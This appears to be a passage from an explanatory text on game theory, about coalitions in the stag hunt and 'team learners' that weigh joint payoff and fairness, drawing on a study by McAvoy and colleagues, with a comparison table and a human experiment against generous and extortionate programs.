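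Agreeing at a meeting to hunt stag also doesn't make the agreement last. If the hunters go back to win-stay, lose-shift afterward, they still stop hunting stag together at the first slip, after about 20 rounds, and can't start again until another meeting. They would then hunt stag together about a sixth of the time. To do better, they would also need to agree to ignore an isolated slip.

Everyone gains when all five hunters change together, but a smaller group may gain by making those it leaves out worse off. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each get 3 when they hunt separately. If two of them choose each other as partners, those two get 4 each and scare away the prey, so the third gets nothing. Ann and Ben both gain by teaming up, although the total falls from 9 to 8. The result is a strong equilibrium, because no group that includes Cat can make a change that benefits all its members.

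If partners could divide their 8 as they liked, no arrangement would last. Cat could offer Ben 5 and keep 3. Ann, now left with nothing, could then offer Cat 4. Joint planning therefore improves the outcome for everyone only if the planners include those the plan affects, or take their interests into account.

### Learners who weigh the joint payoff

Ann and Ben would not have left Cat out if they had cared about the total. The team learners described earlier, from the study by McAvoy and colleagues, consider both the total and fairness, but they don't send messages or plan with their partner. They need more information than win-stay, lose-shift players because they must judge how changing their own strategy would affect both players' payoffs.

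The probability that a team learner aims for a higher total, rather than a smaller gap, is

exp(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the current difference in payoffs and σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, the value used for the donation game, this probability is 61 percent when payoffs differ by 0.1 and about 1 percent when they differ by 0.3. A team learner whose partner takes advantage soon stops trying to raise the total and tries to close the gap.

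The table compares two selfish learners with a mixed pair. "Taking turns" means one player cooperates while the other defects, and they swap roles each round.

| Game | Two selfish learners | One selfish learner and one team learner |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game with b = 2, c = 1 | About 6% of pairs end up cooperating | Most pairs cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma in which taking turns pays most | Usually fail to cooperate | Most pairs take turns |
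| Harmony game, in which cooperating is always the better move | Over 99% always cooperate and earn 1 each | Over 99% take turns and earn 1.25 each |
| Stag hunt | Can settle on the worse equilibrium | Less likely to, but still can |
| Snowdrift game, in which the best reply is the opposite of the other's move | Often one always cooperates and the other always defects | Usually reach a fair and efficient pattern |
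| Hero game, in which players must choose differently and one role pays more | Often one player keeps the better role | Reliably take turns |

The shared radio channel is a hero game, so a team learner could help there by getting the players to alternate.

In the donation game, a single team learner can lead a selfish partner out of mutual defection. Cooperating a little raises the total payoff, because the partner gains b and the learner loses only c. The learner then makes its cooperation depend on the partner's, until the partner also earns more by cooperating. This doesn't work in the stag hunt, because a player who moves toward stag alone lowers the total, so pursuing a higher joint payoff can replace a joint plan only in games where one player can start the improvement alone.

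Learners need to aim for both a high total payoff and fairness. In the donation game, learners who cared only about the total tended to cooperate unconditionally while their selfish partners defected, and those who cared only about fairness tended to get equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues also let the two ways of learning compete in an evolving population. In the donation game, selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 opportunities to revise their strategies, because team learners give up payoff before their partners respond. After about 60 opportunities, even a small share of team learners could displace the selfish ones. A selfish learner never earned less than a team learner when the two met, but two selfish learners did so badly together that a team learner could earn more against a selfish learner than another selfish learner did.

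Given enough time to learn, team learners also took over in the stag hunts. They could not take over in the hero game, where selfish learners already earned the highest possible average payoff but divided it unequally.

People seem to care about fairness in a similar way. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer. Some faced a generous program and others an extortionate one, but students would have earned the most money against either by cooperating in every round. Both groups cooperated about 31 percent of the time at first. By the last three rounds, cooperation had risen to 85 percent against the generous program but was still only 33 percent against the extortionate one.

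Against the extortionate program, full cooperation would have earned a student about 19 cents a round, compared with 10 cents for mutual defection, but it would have given the opponent 37 cents. Selfish learners should still have cooperated. When students knew that their opponent was a computer, they cooperated equally often with both programs.
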